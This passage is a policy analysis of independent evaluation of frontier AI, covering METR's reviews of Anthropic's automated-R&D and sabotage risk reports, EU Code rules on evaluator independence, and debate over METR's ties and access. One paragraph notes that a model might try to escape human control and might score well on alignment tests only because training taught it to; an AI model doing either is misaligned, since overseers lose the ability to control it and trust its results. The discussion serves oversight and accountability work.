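METR had much more information for its next review, for which Anthropic provided a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined whether AI systems that speed up AI research had created a catastrophic risk. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic's report also lists a revised threshold for automated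 research among the changes since its previous report. Providers make the same kind of judgment about their own risk tiers under the EU Code, and METR's disagreement suggests that such judgments can be doubtful even when the overall conclusion seems right.

METR had been less critical in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. The three reviews cover different models and arguments, so they don't show whether Anthropic's case became weaker or METR's standards became stricter.

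Some researchers doubt that outsiders can audit such claims yet. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. METR's October verdict fits this description because it was a best guess by experts, and another group could read the same report and reach a different verdict.

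### Who counts as an independent evaluator?

When a reviewer has to rely on judgment because there is no agreed test, others can't expose a biased result by repeating the work. Readers largely have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know how independent the reviewer is.

Outside evaluators under the EU Code need to be independent of the provider in finances, operations and management. They also need expertise in the risk they are testing and experience evaluating models. The AI Office has begun to turn these conditions into scores. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts asked for clearer criteria, including on financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October but says its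 views may change.

Scores would allow for degrees of independence. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a provider is more independent than one that earns 60%, although neither is wholly independent. The Office has not yet decided how it will treat such cases, so a provider that chooses an evaluator now takes some risk.

The Commission also describes the involvement of outside evaluators as "set out in" Article 55(1)(b) of the Act. That paragraph requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outside evaluators. Meta, as a non-signatory, could therefore argue that the Act lets it rely on its own staff for testing, but this would contradict the Commission's reading.

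METR is a good test of the criteria because it is one of the best-known evaluators and has close connections with the industry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

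The Code's three conditions do not obviously cover friendships. An evaluator could have no financial, operational or management ties to a provider and still find it hard to publish a damaging report about friends. This doesn't show that METR went easy on Anthropic, and METR was willing to criticize in its October review. But the AI Office could ask evaluators to disclose personal ties, as METR did, so readers can take them into account.

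Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review. This would have been hard to reconcile with the Code's rule that evaluators control the publication of their findings, but that rule applies to tests of a model, and METR was reviewing a document. The terms have since improved. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the missing material was important to its findings. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, with no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

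This arrangement answers some of Gyges's objections from a month earlier, but it creates a new difficulty. The six work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, so they can see far more than an ordinary evaluator but also depend more on the company for their daily work. Anthropic could still end their access, though as a signatory of the Code it would normally have to find other independent evaluators for its new models.

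Public officials would be harder for a company to send away. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would combine close access with legal authority. The proposal would require many more staff, since a team of six at each of five companies would take 30 people, or about three-quarters of the AI Office's safety unit.
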